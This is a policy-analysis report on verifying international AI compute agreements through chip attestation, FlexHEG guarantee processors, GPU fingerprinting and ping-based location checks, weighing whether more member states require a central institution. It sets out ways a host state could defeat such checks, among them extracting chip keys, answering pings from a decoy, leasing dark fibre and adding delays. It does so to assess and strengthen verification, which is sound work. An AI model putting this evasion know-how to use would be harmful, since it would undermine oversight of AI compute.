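# Automated hardware attestation and the cost of adding partners to AI verification agreements

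## Why more members are thought to require an institution

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe verification as any process or tool that gives one party to an agreement more confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. In an AI agreement, the rules would mostly concern how much computing a state may use to train AI systems, or what it must disclose about that use. Hardware attestation would automate part of the checking. The chips that do the computing would sign reports about themselves, and software receiving the reports would check the signatures.

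Suppose two leading AI powers have agreed to cap their largest training runs, and each checks the other. Companies from both countries also rent computing in forty other states that host data centres, so a cap that applies only in the two countries is easy to evade. The two powers therefore want the forty states to join the agreement. A common view is that checking in pairs can work for two states but not for forty-two, so the members will have to create an international body to do it.

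An AI chip is a processor built to do the huge volume of simple arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. A data centre is a building that houses AI chips, often many thousands, with the power, cooling and cabling that let them work as one machine. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret called the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A manufacturer can place a private key inside a chip, which can then sign statements about its identity and condition for a distant party to check. This is called remote attestation. The signature shows where a statement came from and that nobody has altered it since, but whether the statement was true when signed depends on the hardware.

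A host state has verified chips operating on its territory. A supplier state has companies that design or make the chips that others use. There are few supplier states. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that as of 2023 the Taiwanese firm TSMC dominated the manufacture of the most advanced logic chips, and Samsung and Intel were the only other manufacturers. Most of the forty newcomers would only be hosts.

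### What the parties need to know

An arrangement to limit AI computing has to establish which chips exist, where they are and what they are doing. A state could report honestly on ten data centres and leave out an eleventh. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states' nuclear declarations are both correct and complete. Completeness is likely to be harder to verify in any system built on signed reports, because an undeclared chip sends no reports.

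Chips are the usual thing to check because they are easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to chips being physical, countable and from a highly concentrated supply chain.

Verification does not strictly require new hardware. Scher and Thiergart stress that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace technical methods that do not exist yet. But a team of inspectors presumably costs about as much in the fortieth country as in the first, so the total cost rises with each new member. Harack and colleagues see a similar difficulty in agreements that focus on people, because oversight of personnel does not scale the way oversight through hardware does.

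### Counting the pairs

The parties pay fixed costs once, however many members there are. These include designing the secure part of a chip and writing the software that checks its reports. The marginal cost of a partner is the extra money, staff and negotiation needed to bring one more state under verification once the system exists. The case for an institution depends on marginal cost, because high fixed costs, if anything, favour growth, since more members can share them.

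The usual argument is based on the number of links between parties. If *n* states all check one another, each deals with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. A central body that checks every member needs *n* links, one to each.

| Members | Pairs | Links to a central body |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
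| 42 | 861 | 42 |

A central body needs fewer links than pairwise checking only once there are four or more members, but the gap then widens quickly. A forty-third state would add 42 pairs under pairwise checking, but only one link to a central body. If both sides of each pair run their own checks, the 861 pairs among forty-two states require 1,722 separate checking operations.

However, the formula counts links without accounting for the effort each one takes. A link to a central body might take much more effort than a link between two members, because the body's staff would have to satisfy every member at once. The formula also assumes that every member wants to check every other. Forty host states with no leading AI developers may not want to inspect each other. If only the two original powers do the checking, each new member adds two links instead of more than forty.

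### Where the argument comes from

The count draws on a body of theory about why states build institutions. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) works from a theorem of the economist Ronald Coase. In the book's example, soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry. Drying the washing indoors would cost the laundry $20,000, while cleaning up would cost the factory $10,000. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can pay it between $10,000 and $20,000 to stop, and both come out ahead without any authority stepping in.

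Coase's theorem requires clear rules of liability, perfect information and zero transaction costs, meaning that organising and striking a deal costs nothing. World politics meets none of these conditions, so Keohane inverts the theorem. He argues that where information is expensive and deals are costly to make, governments will miss bargains that would have suited them all. They build regimes, which are shared sets of principles, rules and procedures, partly to recover those bargains. Regimes also bring economies of scale, because once one exists, each additional issue costs less to deal with than it would without the regime.

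That sentence is about adding issues rather than members. A trade regime makes the next tariff question easier to settle, but that does not mean it makes the next country easier to admit. Keohane (1982) had also focused on issues, arguing that demand for regimes rises as issues become more interdependent. *After Hegemony* allows that ad hoc agreements may be enough where few issues are linked. A narrow agreement on AI computing might be such a case, at least at first.

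*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) offers sixteen conjectures about how states design institutions. The claim about members comes from conjecture C3, "centralization increases with number". Centralisation means that a single focal entity performs an important task, which can be as modest as collecting information. Number means both how many actors affect one another on the issue and how unequal they are. The conjectures follow from a common rational-choice framework, but the paper does not derive them formally.

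Their reasoning for C3 begins with bargaining. As the number of members grows, a central organisation can make decisions easier to reach by replacing many bilateral negotiations, or one cumbersome multilateral negotiation. It also lets states coordinate their operations, gain economies of scale and avoid duplicating or undoing each other's work. Their example is NATO's command structure. So far, this is the same argument as the pair count, stated without the formula.

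In a large group, a cheat may also have little fear of losing the cooperation of the one partner it has wronged. Cooperation can survive if all the others punish the cheat too, but they all have to hear about the offence, and telling everyone takes effort. A central clearing house reduces that effort. Koremenos and colleagues cite the International Coffee Organization, which put together importing countries' reports of what exporting countries had shipped. A centre can also help members settle on one workable arrangement when several are available, as happens with technical standards. Finally, Koremenos and colleagues note that many states can in theory cooperate without a centre, but that this becomes much more tenuous once there is even a little doubt about what each is doing.

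Koremenos and colleagues count safeguards to ensure compliance among transaction costs, so the expense of verifying a partner is one they expect a central institution to reduce.

They also respond to the political scientist Kenneth Oye, who had proposed handling large groups by breaking them up into bilateral dealings. They reply that some issues cannot be split this way for technical reasons, and that others should not be split because success needs everyone to act together. A cap on AI computing could well be in the second group. If one unchecked host state is enough to defeat the cap, sound arrangements with all the others are worth much less.

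The evidence for C3 is favourable but thin. The journal issue that introduced the conjectures also tested them in eight case studies. Its closing article (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001, in *Rational Design*) reports that two of the eight addressed C3 and both supported it. None of the eight was about arms inspection; their subjects ranged from nineteenth-century trade treaties to the treatment of prisoners of war. Across all eight studies, only five tests of any conjecture involved the number of actors, while fourteen involved uncertainty, and thirteen of those fourteen came out as predicted.

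The conjecture in the same article is much weaker than the claim that more members require an institution. Koremenos and colleagues do not equate centralisation with a formal organisation. A powerful state can be the focal actor, as the United States was in the European payments system after the Second World War. They also reject the presumption that more centralisation is always better. For the forty-two states, C3 predicts that some tasks will move to some centre, which could be a new agency with a headquarters but could also take other forms. Keohane cautions that reasoning of this type can show that an institution would perform a needed function without showing that nothing else could.

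### What signed reports might change

Chips that issue signed reports about themselves might be an alternative to an institution. Software can check a million such reports about as readily as one. If the forty hosts run the same models of chip that the two powers already check on each other, then the verifier, the party or program that compares a report with known-good values, needs the new chips' public keys and a list of sites, but might not need a new inspectorate. The forty hosts and two powers would still form 861 pairs, but if each pair takes very little work to verify, growth in membership would not by itself force states to create an institution.

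The closest published statement of this idea concerns trust rather than the number of members. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) observe that states would ideally have a trusted third party inspect AI work and share only its high-level findings, but that a party all the major powers would trust is extremely hard to find or create. They propose that a secure processor attached to each AI chip should fill this role. The claim that such chips would make partners easy to add, and so remove the pressure for a central body, is an extrapolation from their proposal.

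Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect a central body even with automated attestation. They want it to standardise the design, oversee production and keep a registry of chip factories, chips and data centres. Two rivals with no other members to worry about would want most of that work done before they relied on each other's chips. The need comes from distrust of the hardware and would exist with one pair of members as well as with 861 pairs, so it does not show that adding members requires an institution. Harack and colleagues take no side on whether an international institution is desirable. They say that one may not be needed, though institutions are particularly valuable for complicated protocols among three or more states.

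Parts of the older theory also still hold when checking is cheap. Each pair still has to agree on terms, unless newcomers simply accept a standard text. Governments also want to know things that no chip records, such as whether a partner will keep to the agreement when circumstances turn against it. Keohane reports a result from game theory that bargaining among more than two parties may never settle if there are no transaction costs, because under certain conditions some members can always do better by forming a new coalition. It is hard to say how far this would apply to verification, but making pairwise deals very cheap may have drawbacks.

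The technology is not ready either. Ansari says on-chip metering of computation still requires research and development, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to build such mechanisms. It would take four more years, by the same estimate, for them to become widespread enough to use.

Even with the hardware in place, the counter-argument holds only under three conditions. The first is that the reports cover what matters. A signed report covers only the chip that sends it, which leaves out older chips without the necessary features and any chips a state has hidden. Harack and colleagues imagine a flawless system that covers 80% of a state's computing hardware and ask how much its partner should worry about the remaining 20%. They find no short answer, because it depends on the political reasons for the agreement. There are also some facts that no chip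 can detect. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a user searching a computer system for weaknesses, where the device cannot tell whether the user means to repair them or exploit them.

The members also have to agree on who holds the keys. Each chip contains a private key, but separate keys control which software updates the chips will accept, and whoever holds those has some control over every member's hardware. Petrie and colleagues suggest that changes to an enforced set of rules could require signatures from certain important states, or from a large majority of the participants. With two powers, this means that both sign, but with forty-two members it is a voting rule, which is already some way towards an institution.

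The remaining condition is that rivals trust the hardware. A state must be able to rule out that a rival supplier left a backdoor for forging reports. For the most advanced chips, according to Harack and colleagues, this would require extensive verification of what leading design and fabrication companies do, and those companies guard their secrets closely. Without it, states must either use older, slower chips that they can verify or accept that they cannot rule out a backdoor.

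## Getting signed reports from a partner's chips

To bring a new host state under verification, the two powers would first need reports from its chips. Companies already sell remote attestation, which cloud customers use to check that a rented machine is genuine and running the software they expect before they send it anything confidential. States would have a harder task, because the party with the most reason to cheat would also hold the chips.

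### How a chip signs a report

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe the general procedure in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The procedure begins in the factory, where each chip gets its private key. Either the factory generates the key and copies it onto the chip, or the chip generates its own, which never leaves it. With the first method, anyone who obtains the factory's copy can forge that chip's reports. The second avoids this, but the factory still has to make sure that the public key it records came from that chip. Everything the chip later signs depends on the key and the small protected circuit around it, which together are called the chip's root of trust.

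The manufacturer then signs a certificate stating that this public key belongs to one of its genuine chips. A verifier only has to store the manufacturer's public key, which it uses to check the certificate. It can then use the chip's public key from the certificate to check the chip's signature. One stored key is therefore enough to check every chip the manufacturer has certified, which is a large part of why attestation scales so well.

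To request a report, the verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip must include in what it signs. Otherwise the host could save one good report and keep resending it. The random number shows that the chip signed the report after the request arrived, but not when the chip took its measurements. Birkholz and colleagues note that some values may date from when the machine was switched on.

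The measurements are mostly hashes. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. When the chip starts up, code that the manufacturer permanently fixed in the hardware hashes the next piece of code before running it. That piece hashes the one after, and so on, producing a chain of hashes that covers the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware). The report can also include the chip's settings.

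The verifier compares these hashes with reference values, the hashes that approved firmware should produce. It also checks whether the manufacturer has revoked any of the certificates. A manufacturer revokes a certificate that should no longer be trusted, for example because a key has leaked.

NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, runs online services for these last stages. One service takes a report from a GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common type of AI chip), fetches the reference values from a second service, checks for revocation with a third and returns a signed verdict. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, engineers at Intel and NVIDIA, list the same sequence of checks. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* shows that, besides a pass or fail, the verdict has separate fields for details such as whether the service could read the reference values and whether their certificate is good, revoked or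 of unknown status. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* also covers attestation for several of the company's network cards and switches. This could matter for an AI agreement because a large training run depends on the links between chips as well as on the chips.

The verdict also has to have consequences. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), an article from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes hardware security standards, makes this point about verifiers that only log results where nobody looks. A cloud operator can keep work off a machine that fails. A state that receives a failed report from a partner's data centre can request an explanation or an inspection, but neither happens automatically.

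### What a valid report proves

A valid report shows that a chip with a certified key signed a particular set of measurements after a particular request, and that the chip's firmware matched a version on the verifier's list. If a state has declared 20,000 chips under an agreement, the verifier can therefore require reports signed by 20,000 different keys, and the state cannot fabricate any that are missing.

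A chip running approved firmware would produce the same signed report whether it was training a prohibited model or forecasting the weather. The report also doesn't show where the chip is, so officials would have to establish that separately by timing the chip's replies. It doesn't cover chips the state never declared.

Approved firmware can still be harmful. A matching hash shows that the code is on the approved list, but someone has to read the code to know what it does. The Trusted Computing Group considers a state that compels a cloud provider to install compromised software, and concludes that a hash alone would then be worthless to the customer. It proposes either a single trusted audit that every customer relies on, or publishing the software alongside a log that the operator cannot alter undetected. Either remedy would cost about the same for forty states as for two.

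Failed reports are harder to interpret than valid ones. A report can fail because a chip breaks or a network connection drops, and the Trusted Computing Group worries that one bad signal could lead to hardware worth millions being wrongly condemned. Suppose one chip in a thousand fails to report on an ordinary day for innocent reasons. A host with 20,000 chips would have 20 unexplained failures a day, and forty such hosts would have 800. Better equipment might lower the rate, but the number of failures to follow up would still grow with the number of chips, however efficient the cryptography is.

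### What another verifier has to add

In a fully pairwise system, every state might want to do its own checking. The table below divides the work into what verifiers could share and what each would still have to supply. This division is inferred from the procedure and is not stated in the standard.

| Task | Could verifiers share it? | What each further verifier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying the chips | Yes, the manufacturer does it once | A copy of the manufacturer's public key |
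| Reviewing the firmware | Yes, if they trust the same audit | Its own review if it does not |
| Keeping reference values and revocation lists | Yes | A connection to the source, or a local copy |
| Sending requests | Partly | A server, and the host's permission to reach its chips |
| Knowing which chips should answer | Only if the host agrees | A list of chips for each host |
| Following up failures | Only by delegating it | Staff |

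The second verifier would probably have the most to do, because it would have to agree with the first on an audit and a source of reference values. Later verifiers could adopt what those two had agreed, but each one, whether the tenth or the fortieth, would still need a server, the lists, permission from each host and people to deal with failures.

If forty verifiers each sent their own random numbers, every chip would have to answer forty requests in each round of checks. Birkholz and colleagues describe an alternative in which a single distributor periodically sends out a number that all the chips and verifiers use for a time. One report can then serve every verifier, but they all have to rely on the same distributor.

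States could also share the verdicts. A verifier signs its verdict, so other governments that trust the verifier can use the verdict without examining the chip's report themselves. Verdicts can also follow a common format even where each manufacturer's reports look different. According to a 2026 draft standard listed in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, it is unrealistic to expect everyone who relies on such reports to be able to appraise them. The cheapest way for a fortieth state to join may therefore be to accept the verdicts of one of the two powers and do no verification itself. That would be a form of centralisation in Koremenos and colleagues' sense, though it would not require a new organisation.

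Checking NVIDIA's chips is already partly centralised. Intel sells a competing attestation service, but when a customer asks it to check an NVIDIA GPU along with the main processor, Intel passes the GPU's report to NVIDIA and returns an error if NVIDIA's service is down. A verifier can compare the report with reference values on its own machine, but in the set-up that NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes, it still fetches those values and revocation data from NVIDIA. A product for networks cut off from the internet keeps local copies of both, but using it requires an agreement with NVIDIA, according to the company's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. NVIDIA also states that its online service collects internet addresses and the unique identity of each GPU it checks. Even if forty-two states checked one another in pairs, without an international body, they would in practice all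 rely on NVIDIA, an American company.

### Reports of what chips are doing

A cap on training usually limits the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that AI chips perform. Ansari reports that NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters for these operations, as well as for instructions, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power. Having the chip sign its counter readings would not be enough, because NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging and they are accessible through the firmware. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against a party that wants to cheat, and suggests using them for domestic regulation of cooperative companies.

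The researcher James Petrie proposes a more ambitious design, which spreads small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that falls with every authorised computation. When the allowance runs out, the block stops the part of the chip it controls. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for protection against tampering. Makers of smartcards have found that a proper defence takes up space on the chip.

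Even with an accurate total, a verifier doesn't know what the operations were for. Scher and Thiergart describe a way of using such totals called compute accounting. The operator of a data centre keeps a record of its workloads, the verifier confirms as many as it can, and then both sides work out whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a prohibited training run. This method is imprecise because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run that the operator honestly declares as 10²⁵ operations may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a dishonest operator could try to hide other work in the difference.

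Confirming a workload by attestation requires a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or change its contents. In the scheme described in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), keys held in the main processor and the GPU would sign a record of the software present at the start, and a temporary key would sign any code or data the operator loads later. An auditor with the complete logs could then check them against the signatures. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing products of this kind in 2025.

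The main difficulty is that the auditor sees the code and the data, which states would be reluctant to show to a rival. Petrie and Aarne hope to automate the check so that only the result leaves the data centre. They also found in April 2025 that NVIDIA's early version covered only a single server, while large training runs use thousands of chips. Ansari repeats this limitation a year later but takes it from work by the same group, so newer chips may have overcome it. Attestation can support a developer's claim about how a chip was used, but a developer who does not want to produce a record can run other software.

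A verifier can also confirm a record by re-running short segments of a declared training run in a separate data centre and checking that the results match. Many states could share one such data centre, but they would all have to believe that it leaks nothing, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### The FlexHEG design

Petrie and colleagues propose the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, in place of a trusted third party. Each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant case with a much simpler computer called the guarantee processor, which would check the chip's work against agreed rules and sign a statement of the result.

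For strong guarantees, Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions reach the chip. It can then monitor everything going in and out, so nobody has to trust the chip's inner workings, which manufacturers keep secret. The guarantee processor itself would be open to inspection. A modified network card might serve as the guarantee processor, because it already handles traffic between servers, and data centres can replace it without a chip redesign.

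A capped training run might be verified as follows. The developer declares which chips will take part, and their guarantee processors exchange encryption keys to establish which chips belong to the group. During training, each processor counts the operations on its own chip. At the end, the processors combine their counts and sign a statement that the total was below the cap, without revealing the exact total or anything about the model. Every other state could check the same statement, so each additional verifier would add very little work.

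More complicated rules need more complicated checks. The simplest method is to keep logs for an auditor, but this gives up the privacy the design was supposed to protect. The guarantee processor could instead try to classify ordinary workloads automatically. Developers could also declare the structure of a computation, so that the processor only has to confirm the declaration. Or the chip could accept work only through an approved set of software tools, which would make checking easier but restrict what researchers can do.

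The guarantee processors also need one another's public keys. An outside authority could approve each connection, or the processors could look up the keys in a table stored on the device. Manufacturers normally supply such tables. For an agreement among several states, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring hardware production publish its own table, so anyone can check that the tables match. This would avoid having a single party keep the list, but only for states that can afford to monitor production or are willing to rely on those that do.

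Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fastest links to other chips would take about 3% of its computing power, and that encrypting its slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5%. Their rough guess is that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical scenarios, 5% if regulation required it and 20% with high-level political backing.

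The case may be the hardest part. For verification alone, tampering only has to leave visible traces. If the hardware also has to enforce a promise about the future, the case must react to an intrusion by erasing the keys and possibly disabling the chip, while letting out up to 1,200 watts of heat. Protective cases for small cryptographic processors have existed for decades, and when Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices on sale had the highest rating under the American FIPS-140 standard. But Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best of today's cases. There is a prototype FlexHEG that measures a chip's power use, but according to Ansari, nobody has manufactured the full design or tested it against physical attack.

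### How ready the technology is

In April 2026 Ansari classified 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Several appear in more than one tier because they have simple and demanding versions.

| Readiness | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud providers' usage records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
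| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registries, software-based location checks, attestation on existing commercial hardware |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering, proof of training, FlexHEG statements, attestation that can resist a state |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to implementation | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval |

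Commercial attestation is close to usable, but attestation that can resist a state with physical access to the chip still requires research.

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most needed for a treaty among many states are also the least mature. Physical inspection is the clear exception, since it suits a treaty and is available now, but it takes a lot of labour. Cloud providers' records are cheap and plentiful but of little use for a treaty. For agreements between two states, Ansari relies more on location tracking, attestation and supply-chain control, which are closer to ready.

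These ratings are at most weak evidence that pairs can start before larger groups. They are one author's reading of published work, without a survey of experts, and classified programmes may be further along. It is also unclear why a treaty would need stronger hardware than a deal between two rivals, since the most capable potential cheats would be the same states in both.

Estimates of how long the missing hardware would take look further apart than they are.

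| Source | What the estimate covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Developing secure mechanisms on new chips | At least 2 years |
| Scher and Thiergart | Developing a FlexHEG for location checks that fits existing chips | 1–2 years, plus about a year to produce and install |
| Petrie and Aarne | Building FlexHEG into new chips and waiting for them to displace older ones | 3.7–7.9 years |
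| Ansari | Developing the most critical mechanisms and getting them into wide use | 6 to 8 years or more |

Scher and Thiergart's estimate for new chips covers only the time to develop the technology. The longer estimates also include the time that older chips remain useful, which Petrie and Aarne put at 2.7 to 3.9 years, on top of one to four years to change the designs. Ansari's total also includes four years for adoption. So the sources roughly agree on development time, and most of the remaining gap comes from whether they include adoption. Scher and Thiergart also estimate two to five years for FlexHEG in general, and Petrie and colleagues say only that a very high standard of physical security could take "several years".

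Petrie and Aarne count their estimates from when a manufacturer starts active work. If one started at the beginning of 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Governments have the leverage to require such features because chipmaking is concentrated, and Ansari thinks that concentration could erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions or 2036 on optimistic ones.

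Retrofitting is faster because nobody has to wait for old chips to wear out or become obsolete, but somebody has to find and physically access every existing chip. This moves some of the cost from the manufacturer, who pays once, to each new partner.

### When the host can tamper with the chip

All of these reports depend on the private key staying inside the chip. Someone with physical access to the chip and enough skill and equipment may be able to extract the key. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA does not claim that its current protections withstand sophisticated physical tampering, and Scher and Thiergart think that existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable states. Another device can use an extracted key to sign reports as if it were the chip, so the verifier would keep receiving validly signed reports while the real chip did something else.

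Commercial users can often avoid the problem by relying only on machines they control. Birkholz and colleagues observe that a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its own premises but distrust the same device when someone else holds it. Under an international agreement, other parties hold nearly all the chips that a verifier needs to check.

The usual reply is that the protection need not be perfect. Ansari argues that extracting keys one chip at a time would be economically implausible across thousands of chips, even for a state. The aim should be for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find, much as in nuclear safeguards. Seals and cameras might provide this until better cases are available. Petrie and Aarne also describe a case whose exact electrical properties generate the key, so that cutting into the case would destroy the key.

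Simple arithmetic supports the reply. Suppose a host has tampered with 1% of the chips at a large site, and an inspector can always recognise a chip that someone has opened. Examining 300 chips at random would then give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the host had tampered with 10%, 30 chips would be enough. The required sample hardly grows with the size of the site, but each new host needs its own inspections, and it is optimistic to assume that inspectors always recognise tampering. Petrie and Aarne say that the cost per device of defeating a case is difficult to estimate. Scher and Thiergart assume opponents who might spend billions of dollars on evasion. Ansari's argument about scale is plausible, but it includes no cost estimate.

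In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) try to identify chips without the key. Their program makes the processing units within a GPU race to update a shared counter. The order in which they reach it forms a pattern that differs even between chips of the same model, because manufacturing is never exact. Before the chips go on sale, someone runs the program on each one with many random starting numbers and stores the patterns. Later, the verifier sends one of those numbers and compares the new pattern with the stored one. The verifier uses each number only once, so the host cannot replay an old answer.

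They tested this on 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, with ten runs per GPU for each of two starting numbers, or 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. Eight of every ten runs served as the stored record and the other two as later checks. A single check identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they ran two checks and kept the better match, they identified every GPU correctly, and the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval was 98.5%.

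This result is promising, but the sample is very small. A data centre may have tens of thousands of GPUs, and two patterns are more likely to look alike when there are more chips. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the patterns stay stable after chips are moved, restarted or run at different temperatures. They also do not know whether an adversary could simulate a chip well enough to produce its pattern without having it, or run the program faster than expected. Speed matters because they want to combine the fingerprint with a timing check on location. A 1% variation in a 2.9-second run is 29 milliseconds, long enough for light to travel to a point more than 4,000 kilometres away and back. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) also combines a GPU fingerprint with a coarse location check, but keeps the location timing data separate from the fingerprint.

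Fingerprints have another drawback in a large group of states, though Tee and Happel do not discuss it. Unlike public keys, which can go to everyone because knowing one does not help anyone forge a signature, stored fingerprints have to stay secret from the host. A host that had them could send the right answers without the chip. If most members are both verifiers and hosts, they cannot all share one table of fingerprints. Either each verifier registers the chips separately, which multiplies the work, or the members choose someone to keep the table for them.

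### What could be checked now

With existing hardware, the two powers could check the identity, firmware and certificates of the fortieth host's chips for about the same cost as the tenth host's, provided the chips were recent models from a manufacturer whose reports the powers already handle. Software would do nearly all the checking. The extra work would be obtaining the list of chips, arranging access and dealing with failures.

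Signed reports of how chips are used are much less advanced. An auditor could examine signed logs of a modest workload today, but each audit takes expert time and requires the host to disclose what it was running. A few close allies might accept this. A signed total of chip use that any number of partners could check, and could trust even if the host tried to falsify it, needs tamper-resistant metering or something like FlexHEG.

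The weakness of today's keys may also matter less for some partners than for others. Ansari associates the most advanced physical attacks with states that have specialised laboratories, and many of the forty hosts may not have any. Ordinary attestation could be good enough for those hosts years before it is good enough between the two powers. The exception is a host where one of the powers, or a large company from one of them, is secretly helping with the evasion. This is serious because the forty states were brought in to address evasion through foreign data centres.

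## Checking where the chips are

A chip signs the same report whether it sits in the data centre its owner declared or in another country. The two powers need to tell these cases apart, because a chip counts towards the limits of whichever state hosts it. Most of the work on this problem comes from American efforts to stop smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get round the restrictions by buying chips through other countries. In an October 2026 interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The cost figures from this anti-smuggling work are the best available guide to what location checks would cost in a fortieth host state.

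### Timing a reply

Ping-based location verification sets an upper bound on a chip's distance by timing a signed reply. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number to sign, as in ordinary attestation, and records how long the round trip takes.

Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond. The signal has to travel out and back, so a reply after *t* milliseconds means that the chip is at most 100 × *t* km away. Radio signals travel faster, at about 300 km per millisecond, so the limit is looser if the host might have a radio link.

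| Round trip | Furthest the chip can be, by fibre | Furthest the chip can be, by radio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 ms | 30 km | 45 km |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | 3,750 km |

The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 2 milliseconds, the landmark's measurement would show only that a chip in the next room is within 200 km. The verifier can subtract the signing time, but should subtract only the shortest time the chip could need. Otherwise a host that found a way to sign faster could use the time it saved to put the chip further away.

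Suppose a company has declared a chip in Kuala Lumpur but moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. If the chip were in Kuala Lumpur, its reply would reach a landmark there within a few milliseconds. From Shenzhen, the reply would take at least 25 milliseconds, even over a perfectly straight fibre. Holding the reply back until 40 milliseconds have passed would only widen the circle in which the chip could be to a radius of 4,000 km. An ordinary computer left in Kuala Lumpur couldn't answer instead, because it doesn't have the chip's key, and sending the traffic through a proxy would add delay.

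Delay can therefore make a chip look further away, but never nearer. A host might still add enough delay to make the result useless, since the area within 4,000 km of Kuala Lumpur includes most of South-East Asia as well as southern China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that such a wide area would itself look suspicious. The host would then have to explain why a chip that should respond in 3 milliseconds takes 40.

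### Using several landmarks

One landmark places the chip within a circle, and several place it where their circles overlap. If two landmarks are 1,000 km apart and a chip answers each of them in 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km of both. That leaves a lens-shaped area 200 km across at its widest and about 660 km long. A third landmark off to one side would shrink that area further.

If the host delays its reply to the second landmark by 4 milliseconds, that circle grows to 1,000 km and the overlap becomes 600 km across. The larger area still contains the chip's true position. This works only if the verifier treats each timing as a maximum distance. If the verifier treated the timings as exact distances and calculated a single location, the host could use carefully chosen delays to make that location wrong.

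The limit set by the speed of light is often too loose to be useful, so designers tighten it by measuring actual delays on the local internet. An unsigned design outline, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how this would work. Landmarks at known positions ping one another, and each ping gives a delay and a distance. The operators fit a curve that about 95% of these delay-distance pairs fall below, and use it to convert each chip's delay into a maximum distance. To reduce the effect of passing congestion, each landmark pings the chip about 20 times and keeps the fastest reply. The operators then repeat the process over hours or days, and flag a chip only if odd readings persist.

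This calibration gives smaller areas but weakens the guarantee. Suppose ordinary traffic in some region covers 60 km for each millisecond of round trip, instead of 100. A 10-millisecond reply would then place the chip within 600 km. But a host with its own straight cable could reply in 10 milliseconds from 1,000 km away, so the chip would appear at least 400 km closer than it is. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), raises this problem with dark fibre, which is spare cable that a customer can lease for private use.

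According to the outline, attacks of this kind are theoretically possible but expensive and likely to leave traces. IAPS thinks that a central registry of chips would make large-scale deception impractical for most adversaries other than states. That would help against smugglers, but the host under an AI agreement may be a state. Against a capable host, the two powers could ignore the calibrated curve and rely on the physical limit, but they would then have to place landmarks closer to the chips.

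An extracted key would defeat this check as well, because a decoy holding the key in the right place could answer every ping on time. Most GPUs also cannot run the exchange themselves and need the server's main processor to pass messages. The timing still covers the distance to the GPU as long as the processor only relays messages that the GPU has signed. If the processor could sign the messages itself, it could answer on time even if the GPU were in another country.

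### What a location check misses

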